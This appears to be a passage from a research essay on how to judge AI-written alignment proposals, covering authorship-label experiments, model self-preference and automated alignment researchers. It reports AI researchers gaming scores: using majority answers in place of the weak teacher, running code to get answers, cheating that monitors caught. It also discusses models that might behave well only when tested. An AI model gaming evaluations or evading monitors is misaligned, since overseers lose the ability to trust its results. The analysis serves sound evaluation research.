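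These averages don't show whether reviewers could pick out the better ideas within each group, so Si and colleagues calculated the correlation between scores before and after the work. A correlation of 1 would mean the first scores predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean they were no help. The correlation for the overall score was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended, if anything, to turn out less exciting than the others.

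With so few ideas, these numbers are very imprecise. A conventional 95 per cent interval for the overall score runs from about −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ideas and from −0.5 to 0.3 for the AI ideas. Disagreement among reviewers at both stages would also pull the correlation towards zero. The study therefore provides no evidence that reviewers can predict an idea's result by reading it, but reading may still help somewhat. The final scores were also reviewers' opinions, though informed by experiments.

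The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. When they read an idea, they often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. They rarely mentioned missing comparisons with existing methods or high computing costs, which reviewers of the finished papers often criticised. For one AI idea, a reviewer praised a plan to have native speakers assess the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised that change. Researchers dropped a human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main result.

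### Judging finished research

A reviewer usually has more evidence when the work is complete. In July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

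An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 to spend on AI models and access to hardware for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent handled all the engineering and began with sensible hypotheses, much like those the researchers had first considered. Its mistakes were in what it tested and what it concluded. In the personas paper, it used a small set of traits that looked hand-picked and a measure that might have been circular. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet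 Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

Reading seems to have worked in this case. The reviewers gave specific reasons, which others can check at least for the personas paper, since it is now public. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Both reviewers had spent months on the same question, while a typical reviewer has a few hours and may not know the topic well. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments. They note that when NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

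The study also included no good papers, so it can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised one. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the work, which might have made them harsher, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The team saw many of the same failures when they repeated the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol.

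The agent could also ask for AI reviews of its drafts. One reviewer was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But it listed the decisive faults among many trivial ones, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, it is unclear whether the stricter AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

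### How much is left for provenance

Reviewers make enough mistakes that other evidence could improve their judgments, but knowing a proposal's origin helps only if it helps to predict those mistakes. In TASTE, it couldn't have helped anyone choose between two proposals, because both always came from the same model. The same will be true in a laboratory whose research ideas all come from one system. Knowing the source may change how much its staff trust the whole batch, but they can't use it to decide which proposal to fund.

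The 2025 results from Si and colleagues are the best evidence that a proposal's source can still matter after a blind reading. Reviewers overrated the AI ideas by about two points and the human ones by about 0.6. Someone who knew this pattern and the source of each idea could have corrected the scores. That correction applies to one old model and one kind of research, though, and a newer model might need a smaller one or none. The AI agent had also chosen its ideas from thousands of drafts, using a ranking method picked because it predicted well which papers a conference would accept. Choosing ideas that looked promising may therefore explain part of the overrating, but Si and colleagues didn't test this.

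How much weight a proposal's origin deserves also depends on who reads it. In the study by Ho and colleagues, a model given standard instructions was only about 1.2 times as likely to approve a sound plan as an unsound one. Suppose one author's plans are sound half the time and another's a third of the time. The odds that a plan is sound then differ by a factor of two, so knowing the author would be more informative than the model's approval. For human readers the ratio was about seven, so knowing the author would matter much less than their verdict.

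A competent reader can usually tell when an experiment doesn't match its hypothesis, and knowing who wrote the proposal adds little to that judgment. Readers are much less able to tell whether a plausible method will work, but a laboratory can often find out by running it.

Who wrote a proposal could matter most when the proposal depends on fuzzy judgements that nobody can check soon. Safety researchers disagree about these judgements partly because they expect different things of future systems, and an AI author may have expectations that readers can't see in the text. Nobody has measured how well reviewers judge such proposals, because a test would need either a known result or a reliable consensus to compare their verdicts against.

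## Does knowing the author change the verdict?

A reviewer who can't settle a question by reading the proposal may rely on the author's name. If she gives a low mark to a proposal labelled as AI-written, it may be worse than the ones people write, or she may be reacting to the label. Comparing honestly labelled proposals can't separate these causes, because the label always matches the true author.

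An experiment can separate them by putting each label on both kinds of text, which gives four average scores.

| | Label names a person | Label names an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | a | b |
| An AI system wrote the text | c | d |

Within each row, the texts stay the same and only the label changes. Within each column, the label stays the same and the texts change. So

effect of the stated author = ½ [(a − b) + (c − d)]

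effect of the true author = ½ [(a − c) + (b − d)]

An honestly labelled comparison gives only a and d, and a − d is the sum of the two effects. This difference could be zero even if the AI texts were much better, provided readers penalised the AI label by the same amount. Some experiments add a group that sees no labels, as a baseline.

### Swapping the labels

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with literary exercises. The French writer Raymond Queneau had retold a story about an argument on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better fitted a given style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw true labels and some saw swapped ones.

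Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had already used the same three conditions in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, where online workers compared human and AI versions of news summaries, encyclopedia introductions and persuasive paragraphs.

| Share choosing the AI text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, literary style | 49% | 30% | 64% |
| People, literary style | 55% | 48% | 62% |
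| People, summaries | 55% | 39% | 77% |
| People, introductions | 51% | 35% | 68% |
| People, persuasion | 51% | 36% | 68% |

The models split almost evenly when they saw no labels, but chose the AI passage only 30 per cent of the time when they saw true labels. Anyone who ran only the true-label condition would conclude that GPT-4 had written much worse passages. Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. In the three tasks set by Zhu and colleagues, swapping the labels moved people's choices by 32 to 37 points.

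The label in the literary experiment named Queneau, so his fame may explain part of the human result. It doesn't explain the models' result, because Haverals and Martin saw an effect of similar size when they told the models only that a text was "AI-authored" or "Human-authored".

One exercise prohibited the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The models chose this version 29 per cent of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64 per cent of the time when the label said a person wrote it. One model praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People chose it less often with the false label, 18 per cent of the time compared with 39 per cent. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from fewer than 40 choices. But the results suggest that a label can sway a model reviewer even when the rule is easy to check, while people may keep applying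 the rule.

Haverals and Martin also compared the reasons one model gave for choosing between the same two passages under true and swapped labels. When it cited the rules of the style both times, it chose different passages in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when it cited clarity both times. Some of this switching is probably random, since models don't always repeat their choices. Still, a plausible explanation from a model reviewer is weak evidence that the reviewer based its verdict on the content.

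### Guessing who wrote it

Readers also form beliefs about who wrote an unlabelled text. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026; listed on Google DeepMind's publications page), 230 participants read short justifications for moral and everyday choices. One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The justifications came from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, which are now several generations old.

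Participants earned a small bonus for each correct guess about the source. They were right 64 per cent of the time when the AI texts came from the older model and 71 per cent when they came from the newer one. They agreed less with justifications they believed an AI system had written, whatever the true source.

When Garcia and colleagues sorted the texts by true author, participants' agreement followed a different pattern. Participants agreed more with people on everyday choices and more with the AI systems on the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, although the latter result was statistically significant only for the newer model. Some participants apparently liked an AI system's argument and assumed that a person had written it.

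Participants agreed less with arguments they believed a machine wrote, but the belief may not have caused the disagreement. Nobody told them who wrote what, so some may have decided that a machine wrote an argument because they disliked it. The label-swapping experiments are better evidence that belief about the author changes the verdict, because the experimenters chose the labels, which rules out this explanation.

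### Ten stated authors

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which tested models' reactions to many sources. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person; a person from France, China or the United States; an unspecified language model; or one of the four models.

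Without a stated source, the models' average agreement was above 90 per cent for every combination of writer and judge. Stating a source often lowered agreement, usually slightly. The most consistent drop came when the stated author was "a person from China". This drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, at about 6 per cent over all topics and 24 per cent on international politics. It gave one statement in favour of recognising Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85 per cent when the stated author was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle, but an author's expected views have no bearing on whether the statement is right.

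Three of the four models agreed slightly less, on average, with statements that Germani and Spitale told them were their own. On the origin of COVID-19, though, Mistral's agreement was 98 per cent for statements labelled as its own and about 95 per cent for those labelled as the other models'. The effect of a label therefore depends on the judge and the topic, so a laboratory can't remove it by adding a fixed number of points to every AI proposal. These ratings also measure agreement with opinions, and labels may affect judgements of research differently.

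### Models judging their own work

A model reviewer may judge a proposal differently if the same model wrote it, even when no label identifies the author. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. Self-recognition is its ability to tell its own outputs from other texts. A model can have either without the other.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied self-recognition and self-preference in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models wrote summaries of news articles, then compared their own with summaries by people and by each other. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 per cent of the time, and all three models tended to favour their own work. When the team trained models to recognise their own summaries better or worse, self-preference rose and fell with recognition.

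Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels on the summaries. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, and they made none for Llama 2.

A model that votes for its own bad answer may simply be a poor judge, however. If a question is hard enough for the model to get wrong, it may also be hard for the model to mark. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than a rival, replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one, and calculated

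excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers over a rival's better ones with an average probability of 62 per cent. It voted for other models' wrong answers over the same better ones with a probability of about 43 per cent. Only the difference of about 19 points is specific to its own work, so the 62 per cent figure alone overstates its self-preference.

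Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the self-preference measured by the earlier method exceeded this control. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the 2024 summary experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of it did. Both models were more likely to vote for another model's worse summary than for a worse summary of their own. A newer language model decided which summaries were worse, so its errors may have affected that result. Several larger models still showed self-preference clearly above the control on other tasks, but all the judges were older than the models laboratories now use.

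These results suggest that judges' competence is a bigger concern than their favouritism. Models judge badly on questions they can't answer themselves, and alignment research has many such questions. Replacing a self-preferring judge with an unrelated model might remove the favouritism but leave this larger problem.

### Why hiding the name may not be enough

Removing the label removes the effect of the stated author, but the text may still contain clues to the true one. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether changing those clues would reduce judges' preference for their own answers. Five models judged pairs of answers to questions about long passages. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

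Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the rival answer more often when it was correct. People who compared 500 of the original and altered answers judged them equal in quality, so the change probably worked by disguising the author.

They then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Without a difference in style to go by, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, which was their own incorrect one. Poor judgement may again explain part of the original effect. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to a similar set-up, two of three models showed no excess self-preference and the third showed an excess of 6.5 points.

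*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also suggests that style is only part of the cause. It reports that self-preference depends on both the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training.

A model's beliefs from training can distort its verdict even when a text has no identifiable author. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive short texts were. In one example, a model rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 but rated the same sentence with "cannot" 6 out of 7. Human raters gave both sentences 1, since neither contains an argument.

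To test whether the models were only rewarding truth, Zahraei and colleagues trained a model on flattering documents about Soriel Anvik. They had made Anvik up, so no fact could justify a change in the ratings. The model's rating of the bare claim that Anvik is smart rose from 1 to 6. A model trained on critical documents gave high ratings to bare insults instead.

A model trained on a literature that praises one alignment technique might overrate proposals that use it. If a closely related model wrote the proposal, the two may share this bias and the errors that follow from it, and hiding the author's name would not help. Rewriting every proposal in one style may be enough for human reviewers, as it was in Si and colleagues' small check, but it does not remove a bias that a model reviewer shares with the author.

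### When a discount is sound

A reviewer who lowers her estimate of a research proposal after learning its source may be making a reasonable inference rather than showing bias, because a proposal omits much of what determines whether it will work. In the Queneau experiment, by contrast, everything that determined how well a passage fitted its style was on the page, so someone who had read both passages carefully had little reason to consider the label.

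The size of the discount matters as well as its direction. Suppose reviewers who don't know the source give AI proposals a 60 per cent chance of working, but only 40 per cent of them work. One way to score such forecasts is to take the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If f is the forecast and p is the true success rate, the average error is

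p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The average error is 0.28 without labels. If the label leads reviewers to forecast 40 per cent, the error falls to 0.24. It returns to 0.28 at 20 per cent and rises to 0.33 at 10 per cent. In general, a discount improves the forecast if it is less than twice the correct discount. Reviewers can therefore be right to have less confidence in AI proposals and still make their forecasts worse by lowering them too much.

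Medicine has evidence on how people react to a source and why. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave American physicians abstracts describing trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied each trial's rigour and funding statement. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 internists took part, and they knew the trials weren't real.

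The physicians trusted rigorous trials more and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. They also trusted a trial less when a drug company had funded it. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that this loss of trust was similar for high-quality and low-quality studies. His team thought that a trial's methods, not its funding, should be a main factor in how credible it is, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012).

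This argument resembles the content-only view, but it is unconvincing because checking a trial's methods doesn't reveal everything that funding might affect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, found that studies funded by the manufacturer reached more favourable results and conclusions than other studies. Standard assessments of bias could not explain the difference. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists ways in which a sponsor can influence the outcome, including how it frames the question and designs the study, so a trial could follow its plan perfectly and still favour the sponsor.

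The review justifies some discount, but not necessarily the one physicians applied. A company may fund trials of drugs it has good reason to expect will work, so a favourable result isn't always distorted. Discounting rigorous and careless trials equally is reasonable if the sponsor mostly influences the choice of question, which rigour doesn't correct. It is too harsh on rigorous trials if good methods remove much of the sponsor's influence.

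The review also found, in six papers, that the conclusions of sponsored studies were about 17 per cent less likely to agree with their own results. Readers can avoid that part of the problem by ignoring the conclusions and reading the data, without discounting the study itself. Someone reviewing an AI agent's paper can also judge it by its data.

Disclosing who funded a trial doesn't always change how physicians judge it. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a later randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they considered a trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence. People who know that a source can mislead may still ignore the source when they judge the work, so a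 laboratory that discloses an AI author can't assume its reviewers will adjust by the right amount, or at all.

Medical researchers could estimate the effect of sponsorship because they had many sponsored and independent studies to compare. For AI research ideas, the nearest equivalent is Si and colleagues' comparison of scores before and after the ideas were carried out, which is little help in deciding how much to discount today's alignment proposals.

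### A version for alignment proposals

None of the label-swapping experiments above used alignment proposals. A test with alignment proposals could use ones whose results the organisers already know but the reviewers don't, such as the mini-papers and human ideas from Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Someone would first put all the proposals into the same format and style. Each reviewer would then read a selection, and each proposal would carry a randomly chosen label naming a person or an AI system as the author. A separate group of reviewers would see no labels. Reviewers would estimate the chance that each proposal's method had beaten a fixed score on test data.

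The four combinations of true and stated author would show how much the label changes reviewers' estimates. To find out whether that change is useful, the organisers would compare the unlabelled group with a group that saw only true labels. Reviewers would be drawing a sound inference from true labels if the labels reduced the average squared error, and overreacting or discounting the wrong source if the labels increased it.

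The organisers would have to sample each author's proposals fairly. If they instead chose human and AI proposals with equal success rates to make the comparison look even, authorship would not predict success, and any discount reviewers applied because of it would count as a mistake. The organisers would also have to explain the false labels to the reviewers afterwards.

Such a test is feasible. The organisers would need about 390 independent judgements under each label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift in approval from 50 to 60 per cent. TASTE's researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal, so two labels would take under 80 hours of reading. The test would actually need more judgements than this, because several judgements by one person aren't independent.

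Model reviewers, including the model that wrote the proposals, could take the same test. Since the results are known, the organisers could apply the control from Roytburg and colleagues by comparing how often the model approves its own failed methods with how often it approves other authors' failed methods. They could also replace the author's name with another fact about provenance, such as whether a proposal was the only draft or the best of 150. Such a fact may predict hidden faults better than whether the author was a person.

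A discount based on authorship might be too large or too small for a proposal about a much more capable system, even if it improved forecasts about methods for small models. Nobody yet has results from such systems to score the forecasts against.

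## How far can experiments replace judgement of the text?

If someone can run a proposed method and measure the result, it seems to matter less who wrote it. This suggests a middle position, where how much authorship should count depends on the kind of work. A reviewer might ignore who wrote a training method once she has tested it, but still want to know who wrote an argument that nobody can test. To apply this rule, reviewers need a way to tell the kinds of work apart.

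### Sorting the work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, they check whether a precise measurement improved. Much research on AI capabilities is like this, since developers can measure how well a model predicts internet text. Some alignment research is too, such as work to reduce how often a model flatters users or cheats on tests.

Carlsmith calls a second kind of work "normal science". Judging it also means asking whether an experiment was well designed, what explains its result and what that explanation predicts. One of his examples is a study which found that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Another found that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. People can disagree about what such results mean, but rival explanations often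 make different predictions that researchers can test. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging this kind of work. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over biologists, because they can examine a model's internal workings directly and run experiments at computer speed.

Conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate because neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle it by the time people need an answer. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include the original proposal to supervise AI systems through debate, attempts to define agency formally, and overall plans for making advanced AI safe. People still disagree widely about philosophy and predictions of the distant future, and Carlsmith takes this as a sign that they are worse at judging such work.

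These categories depend on the available checks, so an idea can be conceptually deep without being conceptual research in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A question can also change category as new checks become possible. Researchers discussed whether models might only pretend to be aligned long before any model was capable enough for a useful experiment. On the middle view, who wrote an argument about this would have mattered more then than it does now.

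In *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) instead sorts the work by purpose. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments for a given idea of what alignment is, for example to find which training methods raise a benchmark score. Conceptual research improves people's understanding of what they are aiming for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data for harmful examples. He compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

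The two schemes mostly agree, but Cotton-Barratt is more explicit about measurement. He classes benchmark design as conceptual research, although in practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. AI systems could plausibly automate the rest of empirical research without automating benchmark design. A project may therefore look like "number go up" work but depend on a conceptual judgement made before it began.

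In direct work, the author also matters for a reason that has little to do with how hard the work is to judge. Others may correct a false finding by repeating the flawed experiment that produced it, but flawed training data goes straight into a model, as could have happened when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Cotton-Barratt imagines an extreme case, in which a system that already cares about being aligned reflects on each change to itself. This method depends almost entirely on the system starting out with good enough aims, and he acknowledges that it would be hard to be confident that it had.

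### How an AI researcher tests a method

The experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) is a good test of the middle view, because they designed it so that measurements would decide which methods won. They first titled their report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later changed this to the more modest *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to describe and measure.

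The team studied ten such faults, one at a time. For each, they chose three to five benchmarks and a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Four AI "librarians" then searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods, with enough detail to reproduce each one.

Five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 used this survey to look for a better method. Each read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, ranked a few ideas and described the best in a mini-paper. Before anything ran, a monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, or that trained on text from the AI researcher itself or from a larger model. Another monitor rejected methods whose code differed from the mini-paper in any important way, because otherwise a good score might have belonged to a different method from the one described.

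Training then took about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five AI researchers could see it. Each researcher started again with a fresh session and a file of notes on what it had tried. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

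gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. To combine several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. The geometric mean therefore made it hard to win by exploiting a single benchmark.

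### What the measurements showed

The best methods improved the scores for all ten faults, though by very different amounts.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it believes to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
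| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
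| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The AI researchers were trying to raise these scores, so tests they couldn't optimise for are more informative. For each fault, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden. The method that scored best on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on all ten hidden ones. This seems to have required several visible benchmarks, because methods that AI researchers had developed against only one did not generalise.

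Chen and colleagues explain that a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies because someone told it to, and that a method that fixes one may not help with the other. So they deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that used new material but tested for the same problem the method was meant to fix. A good result therefore shows that the method works on unfamiliar questions, but not that the model has become honest in general.

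The methods also worked for training models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these were still fairly small, with at most about 14 billion learned weights. In separate week-long runs, AI researchers worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion weights and reduced all ten faults together.

The remaining test was a Petri audit, which staged conversations of one, three or five turns and rated each on the model's worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length. The audit was the most independent test in the main experiments because the team hadn't used Petri to choose anything, whereas they had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further.

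### Why the human comparison is uneven

On all seven faults for which human researchers submitted ideas, the best AI method scored higher than the best human one. The AI researchers took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Five worked at once, so this was about 32 hours of AI work, while each person had at most eight hours.

The difference in feedback matters more than the difference in time. Each of the 28 people designed a method without seeing how it scored, and Chen and colleagues then carried it out. The AI researchers saw a score after every attempt and could copy and extend each other's code. Their final figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

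The scoring rule especially disadvantaged people who couldn't revise their work. A method scored zero if it failed on one benchmark, even if it helped on most of the others, or if it damaged the model's general abilities too much. No human idea scored above zero on three of the seven faults. Someone who had seen their method score zero might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

The comparison on deception in Anthropic's summary of the work is easy to misread. Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the first figure averages the best methods from several AI runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human idea, so that idea must have closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap.

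Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, AI systems should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods. They also acknowledge that the participants, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

Another part of the experiment is more useful for deciding whether origin matters. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from ideas written by people and compared them with 30 in which the AI researchers chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so the source of the first idea made no detectable difference once the AI researchers could test and revise it many times. The comparison doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary, because the AI researchers could abandon the idea they were given and both groups drew on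 the same published research.

### A good score for the wrong reason

An earlier experiment, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced in April, shows more clearly what a score can miss. It concerned how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Because nobody can yet test this directly, a weak model played the part of the human supervisor and a stronger one the part of the system to be supervised. The strong model learned from the weak model's answers, many of them wrong, and the aim was for it to do much better than its teacher. The score was

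gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the student reaches 75 per cent, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the work in full. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two members of the team spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different suggested starting point, reached 0.97 after five days. Their work totalled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. This comparison is uneven as well, since the AI researchers could invent methods and submit as many attempts as they liked.

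Some of their attempts raised the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one AI researcher noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program worked, an AI researcher realised it could run the program to get the answer.

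Anthropic says that the team detected and disqualified these entries. The answers were more accurate, so the scoring was correct in a narrow sense. But a method that ignores the teacher can't show how a weak supervisor could teach a stronger system, and someone had to look at what the method did to find out that it ignored the teacher. A human researcher could have used the same shortcuts, and a reader should have rejected them for the same reason.

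In the later experiment, AI monitors confirmed cheating in about one case in 40. Only one of these cases ranked in the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. On this evidence, cheating didn't produce the main results. But Anthropic points out that the monitors rely on Claude's tendency to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, which future models may not share.

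### What failed to transfer

Legitimate methods may also work less well outside the conditions in which they were found. Wen and colleagues took two methods that had worked on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

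Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the most effective method, but their paper calls it one of the top ideas and identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the winner's 0.97. So the trial may be weak evidence about the winning method.

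Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the strong model's opinions well enough for the method to work. They tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers. They also warn that automated researchers' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. The search rewards any method that works there, even if it works nowhere else. People who tune a method to one benchmark can make the same mistake, but an automated researcher that makes hundreds of attempts has more chances to make it.

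### From a higher score to a sound method

A reviewer who concludes that a method is sound because its score rose is assuming that the score measures what matters and that nothing important got worse. The later experiment gives reasons to question both assumptions.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten models scored lower on the instruction-following test than before training, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test had only 200 prompts, so it couldn't reliably distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance.

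Any one of these falls might have been bad luck. If the results had been independent and each equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of ten falls would have been 1 in 1,024. They weren't fully independent, because the test used the same prompts each time and some faults shared a model. Even so, the pattern suggests a real loss of ability that the check missed by passing each result separately. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

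A method can also score better on the benchmarks but do worse on other tests. In two further runs, the AI researchers could use only methods that a judge model considered novel. Their best methods did at least as well on the visible benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Someone choosing between the two sycophancy methods by benchmark score alone could have picked the one that did worse in conversation.

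The rebuttal method described earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose a benchmark challenges a model only when its first answer is right. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would also keep its wrong answers when challenged. Repeating the benchmark with new questions of the same type would give the same score and would not reveal the problem.

Some invented numbers show why this matters more when an author makes many attempts. Suppose that, across 150 methods, scores and true improvements in alignment both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r. The top-scoring method will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on the benchmark, but its expected true improvement is only

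r × 2.6 standard deviations above the mean

This is about 2.1 if r is 0.8 and 1.3 if r is 0.5. If r is zero, the winner is no better than an average method. Repeated measurement can remove random noise from the score but can't correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

Nobody can calculate r for alignment, because that would require measuring alignment directly. Petri ratings improved as benchmark scores rose, which is encouraging, but Petri is a proxy too. The correlation may also depend on the author. If an AI researcher often finds shortcuts, more of its high-scoring methods won't really work, so a high score from it is weaker evidence than the same score from an author who rarely finds them. Even after an experiment, then, knowing who wrote the proposal can help a reviewer interpret the score.

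### Whether the result will hold for a stronger model

A method that works on a small model may fail on a much more capable one, and the way Chen and colleagues chose their models makes this hard to assess. They used a model only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark for the fault, so that there was room to improve. This was sensible, but it means that every model's faults showed up on the benchmarks. A more capable model might recognise a benchmark and behave well only during the test. It would then score near the top before anyone applied a method, and the benchmark couldn't show whether the method helped.

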